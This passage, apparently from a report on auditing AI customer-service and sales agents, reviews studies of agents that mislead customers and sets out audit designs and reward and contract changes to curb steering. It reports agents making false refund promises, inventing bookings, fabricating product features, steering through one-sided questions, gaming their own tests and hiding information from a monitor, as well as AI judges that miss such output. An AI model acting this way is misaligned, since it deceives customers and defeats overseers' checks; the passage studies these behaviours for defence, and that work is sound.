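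Return rates also don't capture purchases that customers regret but keep. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chat agent instructed to promote them. Fewer than a quarter of those participants noticed any bias. Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Those whom the agent had persuaded kept their books at about the same rate as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points.

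A return rate would not have revealed a problem in that experiment. The readers may not have been worse off, since a randomly chosen book may suit someone as well as any other. But someone who buys a needlessly expensive laptop is worse off, because they spend more than they need to.

True but one-sided advice would also pass the trial's audit, which checked for false scarcity, false urgency, invented popularity and claims that the site's data didn't support. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* includes a good example from a small experiment. The researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five invented sales situations, once with instructions to be a helpful assistant and once with instructions to sell. One customer wanted an office but might outgrow it after six months. The selling version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower, which was true, but the contract was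 wrong for this customer. Tannenbaum doesn't estimate how often this happens, and five situations would be too few to do so.

Javo's auditors had one label for pushing again after a customer had clearly said no, and another for failing to offer a human when the customer asked for one. The trial paper reports no rate for either. A reward for moving the buyer forward seems more likely to encourage these forms of pressure than any others.

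### Other field experiments

Better-documented evidence comes from seven randomised experiments on a large international shopping platform, analysed in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). One of them, in September and October 2023, involved 44,614 customers who asked a question before buying. Some got an AI chatbot and the rest got an automatic message saying that no service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. More people bought, but buyers in the two groups spent about the same amount each, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed customers towards expensive products.

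Getting no answer is a weak baseline, so the researchers also compared the chatbot with employees and found similar results. A chatbot that could pass customers to an employee outsold employees alone by 11.5%, though that estimate is less certain. Tied results against staff in both studies make Javo's near-equality more believable. GPT-5.2's implied loss is harder to believe because an older chatbot clearly beat having no one to ask, by 16.3%.

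Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found that the chatbot didn't change them significantly, while good reviews rose slightly. They acknowledge that returns understate dissatisfaction when sending items back is inconvenient. The platform gave them no transcripts, so they couldn't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive writing. Across the seven experiments, inexperienced shoppers responded most, which fits either explanation because they had the most to learn and may have been the easiest to persuade. This study isn't fully independent either, because one of its authors worked for the platform and two others consulted for it.

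A randomised experiment on a livestream shopping platform found a smaller gain in sales but a clearer sign that customers benefited. Access to an AI assistant raised sales by 3% and cut the return rate by 12.55% (Nordqvist, 2026, *An AI shopping assistant increased sales in a livestream experiment*). The lower return rate suggests that customers benefited because those who had bought under pressure would probably have returned more.

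Javo's results also differ sharply from what researchers found before modern language models. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, some from employees and some from scripted bots. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. According to Luo and colleagues, customers thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when they knew it was a bot, and disclosing later in the call reduced the drop in purchases.

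That gave sellers a strong reason to hide the bot. The reason may now be much weaker, since Javo said in its greeting that it was AI and still matched the staff. But Javo's customers started the conversation, whereas Luo and colleagues' bots called people, and the Javo trial had no group in which the agent concealed that it was AI.

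## How to test whether a better metric was earned by steering

Suppose a broadband company releases a new version of its support agent, and the resolution rate rises from 60% to 65%. The rate alone can't show whether the new version solves more problems or just gets more people to stop asking. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), a study of AI travel agents, notes the same limitation for conversion. The company needs other evidence about the same customers, and it has to start preparing to collect it before the release.

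### Keep a random group on the old agent

The company should leave a random 10% or so of customers on the old version until it has finished following both groups. Without that comparison, a quiet month or a repaired network fault could explain almost any change. It should randomise by customer, not by conversation. Otherwise a customer misled by the new version may come back and be served by the old one, and the follow-up will mix the effects of the two versions.

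The held-back customers miss the improvement. With 10,000 conversations a month, the group accounts for 1,000 of them, and a five-point difference sends 50 more to employees. At the $5 to $26 per conversation that Intercom's chief executive quoted, that costs $250 to $1,300 a month. The comparison also reveals only differences between the versions, so it will miss a false refund promise that both make.

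### Follow customers across channels for several weeks

For both groups, the company should count how many customers contact it again about the same problem by chat, email or telephone, and how many later receive a refund, cancel or dispute a charge. The count should run for at least 30 days, and longer than any delay the agent commonly promises. This would catch the broadband agent's false promise of a refund within ten days.

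T-Tech's live test of its referral-support agent shows the value of tracking repeat contacts for longer than 48 hours. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, the new agent's advantage over the old bot in repeat contacts shrank from 5.2 percentage points at 48 hours to 2.9 points at five days, when the rates were 39.8% for the new agent and 42.7% for the old bot. Subtracting the 48-hour rates shows that 10.9% of the new agent's customers first came back between 48 hours and five days, compared with 8.6% of the old bot's. If the rates cover the same conversations, that difference is far too large to be due to chance. It may be harmless, since people waiting for a referral bonus have reason to ask again later, but some answers may also have turned out to be wrong only after a few days.

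Following customers misses those who give up for good, never discover the error or keep a purchase they regret. It mainly requires staff time to match phone numbers, email addresses and chat accounts, and it delays the results by a month.

| Measure, compared with the old agent's group | If the agent solves more problems | If the agent steers people away | Innocent explanation for a bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
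| Confirmed and assumed resolutions | Both rise | Only assumed resolutions rise | A new chat window makes it harder to say thanks |
| Repeat contacts by phone and email | Fall | Rise while repeat chats fall | The agent correctly sends some cases to the phone line |
| Refunds and cancellations in later weeks | Fall or hold steady | Rise | The agent explains customers' rights better |
| Offers of a human | Fall, and fewer customers ask for one | Fall, while customers ask repeatedly or telephone | The old agent made needless offers |

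No single row is conclusive. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test in which an assistant's offers to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% of responses to 2.49%. Actual handoffs barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the new version had probably dropped offers that few people needed. However, the test had only about 1,300 users in each group and could have missed a modest fall in handoffs. An auditor who counted only offers might have suspected that the assistant was keeping users from reaching a human, so auditors should count offers, customers' requests and completed handoffs separately.

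### Ask customers what they believe the agent told them

A few weeks after the conversation, the company should contact a random sample of customers whose conversations counted as resolved. It should ask whether the problem is solved, what the agent told them and what they expect to happen next.

Suppose 400 customers from each group reply. Of the old agent's customers, 10% say the problem remains, compared with 16% of the new agent's. The real resolution rates are then

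$$0.60\times0.90=54\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.65\times0.84=54.6\%$$

Almost all of the improvement has disappeared. With samples this small, the real change could be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of three and a half, but a five-point gain is unlikely.

Asking customers whether they felt steered is much less useful. In one version of the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chat agent was told to hide that it was promoting sponsored books. Of the participants who used it, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% noticed any bias. On the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. People who used the chat agents were also more satisfied than those who searched. Complaints have a similar weakness, since the trusting simulated customers in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* detected only about 32% of the agents' lies.

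The auditor then compares each answer with the transcript and with the account records and rules in force that day. If the broadband customer expects an automatic refund because the agent promised one, and the rules do not allow it, the agent deceived her. If the agent said that an employee would decide, she misunderstood, although many identical misunderstandings would suggest misleading wording. The comparison can also expose omissions, such as an agent's failure to tell a laptop buyer that the battery lasts only two hours.

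Testing what customers believe can't expose pressure that leaves their beliefs true. For purchases, the auditor can show buyers the comparison the agent could have given them and ask whether they would choose the same product again. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they revealed which books were sponsored. The share of books kept then fell five points among persuaded readers, compared with 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

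Getting enough replies is the hard part. Only 9% to 10% of T-Tech's customers answered its satisfaction survey, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Calling people or paying them for a reply would help. If each reply takes 15 minutes to collect and check, 800 replies take 200 hours.

### Have blind reviewers check the claims

Customers can't report a false statement they believe, so reviewers should also read transcripts. T-Tech's assessors were employees who had passed an exam on example conversations. They received random samples from each version, mixed together, without knowing which agent had written each one or how automated judges had scored it. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category, and about 95% of items reached that level of agreement.

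Reading transcripts this carefully takes a lot of time. The assessors checked 722 conversation segments from the new agent for critical errors. If all five read every segment and spent four minutes on each, the work took about 240 hours. A company could have one person read everything and four more read only the disputed cases, but it would then miss errors the first reader overlooked.

Reviewing an agent's claims can also miss steering done through questions. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers choosing between two products, one of them sponsored. An AI asked each shopper which of two features mattered more, and a separate recommender, which had no information about the sponsorship, chose a product based on the answer. When the question was neutral, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases (n = 40).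 When the questioner had instructions to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases.

The shoppers answered every question honestly, and the recommendation followed from their answers. A shopper who cares most about sound might truthfully say that comfort matters more than battery life, and never hear about the headphones with better sound. A milder instruction that mentioned the platform's benefit from the sponsored product but told the questioner to stay helpful did not change any choices. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided questions can change what shoppers choose, but not that agents commonly ask them. Reviewers should still record which needs the agent failed to ask about.

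### How many conversations to read

If steering affects a share $q$ of conversations, a random sample of $n$ misses every case with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If steering affects 1% of conversations, a sample of 500 has about a 0.7% chance ($0.99^{500}$) of missing every affected one. If it affects 0.1%, that chance rises to about 61% ($0.999^{500}$), and the auditor needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case. An auditor who finds no cases in 500 conversations still can't rule out rates up to about 0.6%, which would mean 600 affected conversations in a month of 100,000.

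A small sample can expose steering that needs fixing, but showing that the new version steers more often takes far more reading when steering is rare. If the rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the auditor would need to read roughly 4,700 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Sampling by customer group helps when an agent targets particular people. Suppose steering affects 0.1% of all conversations, all of them in a group that makes up 2% of traffic, so the rate within that group is 5%. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten from the group, whereas a sample of 100 from the group alone would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one case of steering. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each group's rate by its share of traffic, here 0.02 × 5% = 0.1%.

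The groups are hard to choose because nobody knows in advance which cues an agent has learned to use. Reasonable candidates include people who say they are bad with computers, people who ask to cancel, and people whose questions the documents don't cover. Part of the sample should stay fully random in case these guesses are wrong.

Differences between customers can affect recommendations much more than the incentive does. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a test of how often GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, recommended a sponsored option. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. Advice may reasonably depend on wealth, but an auditor who tested only poor customers would have seen few sponsored recommendations at any commission.

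### Change only the incentive and watch the advice

An auditor can also test the agent away from live traffic. Scripted customers ask the same questions with the same records, while the auditor changes only the agent's instructions about commission or targets. If the auditor repeats each conversation enough times to allow for the model's randomness and the advice still changes, the incentive caused it. Checking beforehand that the agent knows what the customer is owed, as KnownLieBench does, also helps.

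TourMart comes close to this design. Liu instructed a language model playing a travel agent to maximise the platform's commission, and it wrote messages recommending trips. For each one, Liu also prepared a plain template listing the price, commission rate and extras. A second model, playing the traveller, read both versions and rated how well the trip seemed to fit, how much it trusted the message, how risky the trip seemed and how urgent the choice felt. The traveller accepted the trip if

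$$(u-p)+\mathrm{clip}(\lambda\,c\cdot\phi\,b,\;\pm\kappa b)\;\geq\;\tau b$$

Here $u$ is the trip's value to the traveller, $p$ its price, $b$ the budget and $\tau$ the traveller's threshold. The vector $\phi$ contains the four ratings, and $c$ contains their fixed weights. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the message matters, and $\kappa$ caps its effect. In the main test $\lambda$ was 1 and $\kappa$ was 0.05, so for a traveller with a $2,000 budget no message could add or subtract more than $100. Trips that were far too expensive failed regardless of the message.

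Liu tested 143 pairs. With Alibaba's Qwen-14B as the traveller, the commission message turned 12 refusals into acceptances and one acceptance into a refusal, a net increase of 7.69 percentage points in the acceptance rate (p = 0.003). With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it turned five refusals into acceptances and no acceptances into refusals, but the increase of 3.50 points was not statistically significant. A follow-up with 270 pairs found a statistically significant increase of 2.96 points.

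Quoting such a result in a compliance report as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions, as Liu suggests, would overstate what the test measured. Liu chose travellers close to their threshold, whom a message could tip, but ordinary traffic contains many who would accept or refuse regardless. The travellers were also language models. The two texts differed in more than the incentive, and almost any friendly sales message might beat a bare template. A better baseline would be messages from the same model when instructed to maximise the traveller's welfare. Liu's simulation included that condition, but the paired test did not use it. The test also does not measure steering through the choice of which trip to recommend.

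The scripted cases must include some in which honesty prevents the agent from succeeding. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models as sellers who knew their product's defects, with a scripted buyer asking five factual questions. The rate of false or misleading answers had a slope of 0.087 against the product's quality, from good to known-defective, but only 0.010 against the size of the stated incentive. An auditor who varied the bonus while the agent sold only good products would probably have found nothing. For support agents, the cases to include are refunds they can't authorise and faults their documents don't cover, among others.

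Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of five settings, and the rankings barely correlated (0.055 on average). Because a good score in one setting predicts little about another, a deployer needs tests built from its own products and rules. Standard sycophancy tests had also failed to detect the booking agent's lies.

These tests can be cheap, since scripted customers cost little more than the model's running time. But they can miss bluffing that an agent learned in training, because the agent may bluff whether or not its instructions mention a bonus. To detect that, the auditor has to run the same scripts on versions from before and after the training, and the vendor may be the only one with the earlier version.

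### When business pressure rises

There is only weak evidence for checking an agent's messages most closely when sales are falling. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulations in which AI agents, typically four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents sent each other 2,583 emails, and the paper classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained verifiably false claims.

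Falling revenue did not detectably make such emails more likely. The odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no difference, but only 196 emails had the revenue measure and the 95% interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so even a more than doubling of the odds might have gone undetected. The odds were 1.58 times as high when stock was low, though this association was weaker and no longer statistically clear when other AI judges classified the emails. They were 1.65 times as high when the sender had received a misaligned email from the same business. These emails were between businesses, not to customers, and the associations may not be causal. Still, an auditor could reasonably take extra samples from days when stock is short.

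The study also found that 137 of the false claims concerned payments the agent could have checked in its bank ledger, and in 73% of those cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Auditors therefore still need to compare a support agent's reply with the customer's account, even when the activity log shows that the agent opened it.

### What AI judges can and can't check

An AI judge can read every conversation for much less than a human reviewer would cost, but it may miss many of the misaligned ones. Li and colleagues compared their judge's labels with one researcher's on 50 emails. The judge caught 57% of the emails the researcher had labeled misaligned and correctly cleared 97.7% of the rest. Those figures probably correspond to four of seven emails and 42 of 43, so the 57% is very uncertain.

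Suppose a judge with this accuracy reads 10,000 support conversations, of which 100 involve steering. It flags 57 of those and about 228 harmless ones. People then read 285 conversations instead of 10,000, but miss 43 cases of steering. If the auditor used the same judge on a random sample of 500, the chance of finding no real case would rise from 0.7% to almost 6%.

The judge works better when it only has to list claims and a program checks them. When Li and colleagues repeated the classification with judges from two other companies, 72% of the disagreements over misaligned emails arose because one judge missed a checkable claim. When both judges extracted comparable claims, a fixed program that compared the claims with the simulation's records almost always gave the same verdict. A deployer can likewise have a model list the agent's claims about refunds, prices and stock, and have ordinary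 software check them.

The auditor also has to ask the judge the right question. In Li's shopping experiment, an AI judge read 20 conversations in which the agent had asked one-sided questions, and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. When asked separately whether the agent had covered the important trade-off, the judge flagged all 20 conversations.

General quality scores are even less useful for explaining why sales rose. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, had an AI judge score 60 sales conversations conducted by human staff at a Chinese matchmaking service. The combined score had a correlation of only 0.272 with whether the customer paid, and the score for remembering earlier details had almost none. They then gave more weight to the qualities that tracked sales, which raised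 the correlation to 0.351. The new weights may help a sales manager, but they make the score less useful to an auditor, who needs a measure that can fall while sales rise.

### Who should run the audit

A vendor that earns money from each counted outcome should not choose the sample, write the criteria or grade the results. Even an honest vendor has a reason to be lenient each time it decides whether a vague reassurance counts as a false promise. Zendesk evaluates the outcomes it bills for, and the head of the company that operates Javo is the source of its good guardrail results.

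The vendor has to supply complete transcripts, tool results and version histories, and the deployer supplies refund and telephone records. The auditor should draw the sample from the full log, including conversations that the vendor excludes from its metric, and should write down the measures and pass marks before seeing any results. The vendor can then dispute individual findings by citing evidence in the records.

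The deployer also has a stake in the result. Its support manager may get credit for a higher resolution rate, and the deployer and vendor both profit when an agent talks someone out of cancelling a gym membership. For ordinary support, the deployer's complaints or compliance team is probably independent enough. For sales and cancellations, an outside auditor on a fixed fee is worth the extra expense.

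Reviewers need to be independent even when the review is blind. T-Tech's assessors couldn't favour one version, because they didn't know which they were reading, but they still applied their employer's definition of an error. A deployer that can't afford a full outside audit could have an outsider regrade about a hundred randomly chosen conversations that its own reviewers have judged, including many they passed.

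## How to change the reward or the contract so that steering pays less

An audit can find steering, but the next version of the agent may learn it again if the reward or the fee still favours misleading customers. Vendors and deployers can weaken that incentive in several ways, from adding a line to the prompt to using a reward that ignores customers' reactions.

### Instructions and filters

Telling the agent to be honest is easy, but it doesn't change the agent's incentive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested such instructions in a simulated marketplace where four language models wrote listings for real products. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, and could add other features to its own listing. Under competition, even models told to be honest had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%. The researchers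 define this rate as the share of added features that the product's record doesn't support, although the paper's summary describes the result as a majority of listings.

They then tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. When the prompt also pressed sellers to win, 43% to 93% of the added features were still false, compared with 82% to 99% with no honesty instruction. Only a warning that described the penalty for lying made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models are old, and some newer ones never lied on KnownLieBench, so the choice of model may matter more than the wording.

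A deployer can also take sales targets out of the prompt, with similarly uneven results. In *CogManip* (2026), instructions to push users towards an option changed DeepSeek-V3.2's manipulation tactics but hardly affected GPT-5.4. Zaman and colleagues found that incentives had clear effects when built into a task's payoffs, but much weaker effects when the prompt only mentioned them. Deleting a sentence about commission from the prompt is therefore unlikely to undo behaviour the model learned from rewards in training.

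Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. They mixed in general safety examples, but most of the harmful behaviour remained even when these made up 75% of the data. Examples written for the job may work better, as Javo's limit examples seemed to. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model learned from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from learning to invent bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead.

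A filter removes only the steering that its judge detects, so training can strengthen whatever the judge misses. In the therapy task, GPT-4o-mini detected most harmful replies as the judge, but the model being trained still learned to give them from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

### Penalties for misleading customers

A developer can reduce the reward when a reply breaks the agent's rules. One test in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.4 and 1, depending on how well the reply followed the rules. The hallucination rate fell from 26.7% to 17.2%, while the share of replies that met the customer's need fell only from 60.2% to 59.1%.

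That requires someone to write the rules and a judge to apply them. A marketplace that can't check sellers' claims has to rely on complaints, and Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for this situation. Each seller has a reputation $r$ between 0 and 1, which affects how many buyers it gets and recovers slowly after a fall. In each round, the platform reduces it by

$$P=c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\;D-\tau)$$

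where $D$ is the complaint rate, $\tau$ is the rate that the platform forgives and $c$ sets the overall severity. Forgiving some complaints protects honest sellers, since satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The factor $\lambda$ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and each lie produces fewer complaints. The researchers used a $\tau$ of about 7.5% and a $\lambda$ of about 3.6. A seller with a 7% complaint rate therefore loses nothing. At 17.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one whose reputation is near zero.

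Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty with no forgiveness. Buyers also fared better than under the other penalties tested. But the penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. It protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers. The sellers became more honest only when the program also gave them a short note after their rating fell, suggesting that they reconsider what might have lost them sales. When the note stayed in the prompt, the fabrication rate fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

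A contract penalty that lowers the vendor's fee can change a support agent's behavior only if the people who build the agent modify it in response.

Forgiving some complaints also lets an agent mislead a small group of customers without penalty, which is the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues observed. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, and an agent misleads only the most trusting 2% of customers. Even if all the misled customers complained, the overall complaint rate would be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%, still below the 7.5% threshold.

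A warranty compensates the individual customer, so it doesn't depend on an average. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where all buyers and sellers were copies of GPT-4o, sellers could attach a warranty to a listing by depositing money that the buyer could claim if the product was worse than advertised. An honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality product, and a dishonest one earned $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. With an $8 deposit, a successful claim turned that $6 into a $2 loss. If buyers claim the deposit on a share $q$ of false listings, cheating earns $6 − 8q$ dollars on average, so honesty pays better once $q$ exceeds 25%.

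With reputation scores alone, an average of 45.8 sales per run were counterfeit. Adding warranties reduced this to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. The researchers then planted messages among the sellers to put them under financial pressure. Warranties kept counterfeit sales at or near zero when the messages described higher platform fees or debt. But when the messages described a price war, there were 8.0 counterfeit sales with warranties and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that thin profit margins make warranties less effective. However, the platform had fixed all prices, so margins never shrank, and each condition had only five runs.

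A deployer could similarly require the vendor to pay any customer whom the agent misinformed. In the router example, a vendor paid $0.99 per resolution earns about $24 more per hundred conversations if the agent guesses confidently than if it asks the clarifying question, but the guesses mislead 40 customers. If a quarter of those customers made a claim and the vendor kept its fees, a payout of more than about $2.40 per claim would make asking the question more profitable, though the other 30 would get nothing.

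A liability rule goes further by requiring the seller to solve the problem. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 to simulate both customers and experts. The experts know whether a customer needs a cheap or an expensive treatment, as a mechanic or a doctor might. In single encounters without liability, experts with no special instructions always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and customers stayed out of the market. When the experts had to give a treatment that worked, every customer took part, but the experts still overcharged. The average price was 8 for either treatment, so a customer whose problem was worth 10 to solve kept about 2, little more than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out.

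The liability rule worked so well partly because the program made it impossible to break, whereas a real customer has to notice the failure and prove it. Weaker rules had mixed effects. With the default experts, letting customers recognise experts they had used before raised customers' total income over 16 rounds from $103 to $184. When the experts had instructions to maximise their own earnings, the same change lowered it from $160 to $55. Telling experts to care only about fairness, or only about the two sides' combined income, nearly eliminated cheating in single encounters. This worked much better than the honesty instructions in Yang and colleagues' marketplace, perhaps because it replaced the selfish goal instead of adding a rule to it. But experts who cared about combined income charged so little that they lost money, so a vendor is unlikely to choose that instruction.

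### Changing what counts as success

A deployer can also leave the customer's reaction in the metric but count it differently. The table shows the effect each rule would have in the router example, where the agent can guess, ask which lights are on, or hand the customer to an employee immediately. It assumes that customers who ask for more help after a guess also reach an employee.

| Counting rule | Confident guess | Clarifying question | Immediate handoff |
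|---|---|---|---|
| Silence after an answer counts | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Same, but a longer window catches 80% of quietly misled customers | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Same as the first rule, but every handoff also counts | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Same as the first rule, but only a justified handoff also counts | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Only verified fixes count | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |

Paying for every handoff would be a mistake because the vendor would earn the full fee whether the agent guessed or gave up immediately, and less if the agent tried to diagnose the problem. In the fourth row, a handoff is justified only if the agent has asked the diagnostic question and hasn't already given an unsupported answer. Asking the question then earns the vendor the most, but the deployer pays 35 handoff fees per hundred customers on top of the employees' time. Fin's billable handoffs are similar, but they cover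 only cases for which the deployer has written a Procedure.

A field experiment at Alibaba gives some support for paying for early handoffs. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that when the AI handed a chat to an employee because the question was beyond its abilities, repeat contacts and ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of chats that employees handled throughout. When it handed over because the customer had become frustrated, repeat contacts were six percentage points higher and ratings 0.93 points lower. Frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

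A longer window is easy to write into a contract, but it delays payment and slows training. Liang and colleagues avoided the delay by having a language model simulate the outcome of each purchase before the evaluator rated the conversation. The simulation has to use the product's record rather than the agent's claims about it, or any false claims would be true in the simulation.

For sales, the simplest change is to pay for purchases net of returns. With the invented figures from earlier, a $20 commission on gross sales pays $2,200 for the version that sells 110 laptops and $2,000 for the one that sells 100. On net sales, it pays $1,800 and $1,900 respectively. The contract should not deduct returns caused by a courier or the warehouse, so the deployer has to record the reason for each return.

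An agent rewarded on net sales still gains from selling an expensive laptop that the customer doesn't need but keeps. Liang and colleagues used a score closer to the customer's interest. A purchase scored −1 if the product failed to meet the shopper's requirement. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a $1,900 laptop scores 0.37 if a $700 one would have done. In their study with people, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16 and the one trained with simulated consequences averaged 0.43. A shop could use this score only where it knows what the customer needs, and it would earn less whenever the agent steered a customer to a cheaper product.

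Paying only for verified fixes removes the reward for false reassurance, because the vendor needs evidence such as a completed refund or a connection that stayed up for a week. The price per fix would have to rise, from $0.99 to $1.15 in the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, or to $2.30 if records could confirm only half of the solved problems. Many problems, such as questions about how to use a product, leave no record, so this rule suits refunds and repairs better than advice.

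### Taking the customer's reaction out of the reward

A more thorough change is to score what the agent wrote or did, regardless of how the customer responded. T-Tech's reward for supported claims scores text this way. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents on recorded actions, with a reward of 1 if the agent passes every check the task requires and 0 otherwise. The checks can include whether the final database is correct, whether the agent used its tools properly and whether its replies included necessary facts such as a confirmation number. An agent that promised a refund without issuing it would fail the database check, even if the customer was pleased.

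These checks don't penalise an extra false statement if the database and the required facts are right. They also need a correct answer to compare against. People labelled the correct final database for each of τ-bench's retail tasks (*Counsel*, 2026), and a company training on its own support cases would have to do the same for every case.

Even a correct final record can come from the wrong behaviour. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes a telecom test in which both the agent and the simulated customer could carry out repairs. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's early gains came largely from getting the customer to do the work. When training credited individual steps differently, the agent used its own tools more, and its average reward was 0.50 instead of 0.20 after the same amount of training.

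Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives keep the outcome in the reward but exclude any gain that comes through a protected variable, in this case the customer's belief. Let $a$ be the agent's reply and $Z_{\bar a}$ the belief that the customer would hold after some default reply $\bar a$. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

which is the outcome it would get if it gave reply $a$ but the customer believed what the default reply would have led her to believe.

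In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the reward is calculated as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path.

In the router example, the default reply could be "I'm not sure". If that reply left customers doubtful enough that only 10% of those with a wrong answer left without complaining, the confident guess would score 0.27, which is lower than the score for asking the question. But a correct explanation also works by changing what the customer believes, so it could lose credit too. The method therefore suits an agent that issues refunds or resets passwords much better than one that explains products.

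It is also difficult to calculate, because nobody can observe how a customer would have acted with a different belief. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't measure the effect beyond a single step without further assumptions, so a developer would probably need a simulated customer. Side effects also remain. In their simulation of a content recommender, users' tastes drifted more slowly under the new objective but still drifted, because even random recommendations changed them.

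Another method deals with steering spread over several turns. A sales agent might first ask a one-sided question and then recommend the sponsored headphones that the answer favours. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the question credit for the later sale. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step only on

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the agent's action, $r^{I}$ the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ an approval score. The approval score is a reviewer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what actually happened. The one-sided question would earn only what the reviewer thought of it.

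In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were too easy and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, which would have helped it predict the correct decision. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and MONA prevented this. But when the approval score came from running a frozen copy of the model on the summary and checking its decision, the model again learned to hide the nationality in the summary.

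For this reason, the MONA researchers object to Liang and colleagues' method of showing evaluators the consequences. In customer service, each method covers a weakness in the other. As its developers acknowledge, MONA can't stop a single false reply that the reviewer approves of. The broadband agent's refund promise is one such reply. Liang and colleagues' method can expose that promise by simulating its consequences, but it could also reward a series of harmless-looking steps that ends in a misleading sale.

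Good reviewers are expensive, but an agent trained with a cheaper one may learn very little. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed published data from MONA's third experiment, a grid game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. The agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect reviewer. Heath then replaced the perfect reviewer with a trained classifier. The best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect reviewer. It was trained for at most a few thousand steps, against about a million, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

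A reward based on text or records doesn't directly measure whether the agent helped. A reviewer can approve well-supported instructions that don't fix a customer's router, and a model can learn to write what the reviewer likes. The company should therefore keep measuring repeat contacts, refunds and complaints, and use them to block a release or to investigate the reviewer's mistakes. If it instead releases whichever approved version has the highest resolution rate, customers' reactions will shape the agent again.

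### What the law already forbids

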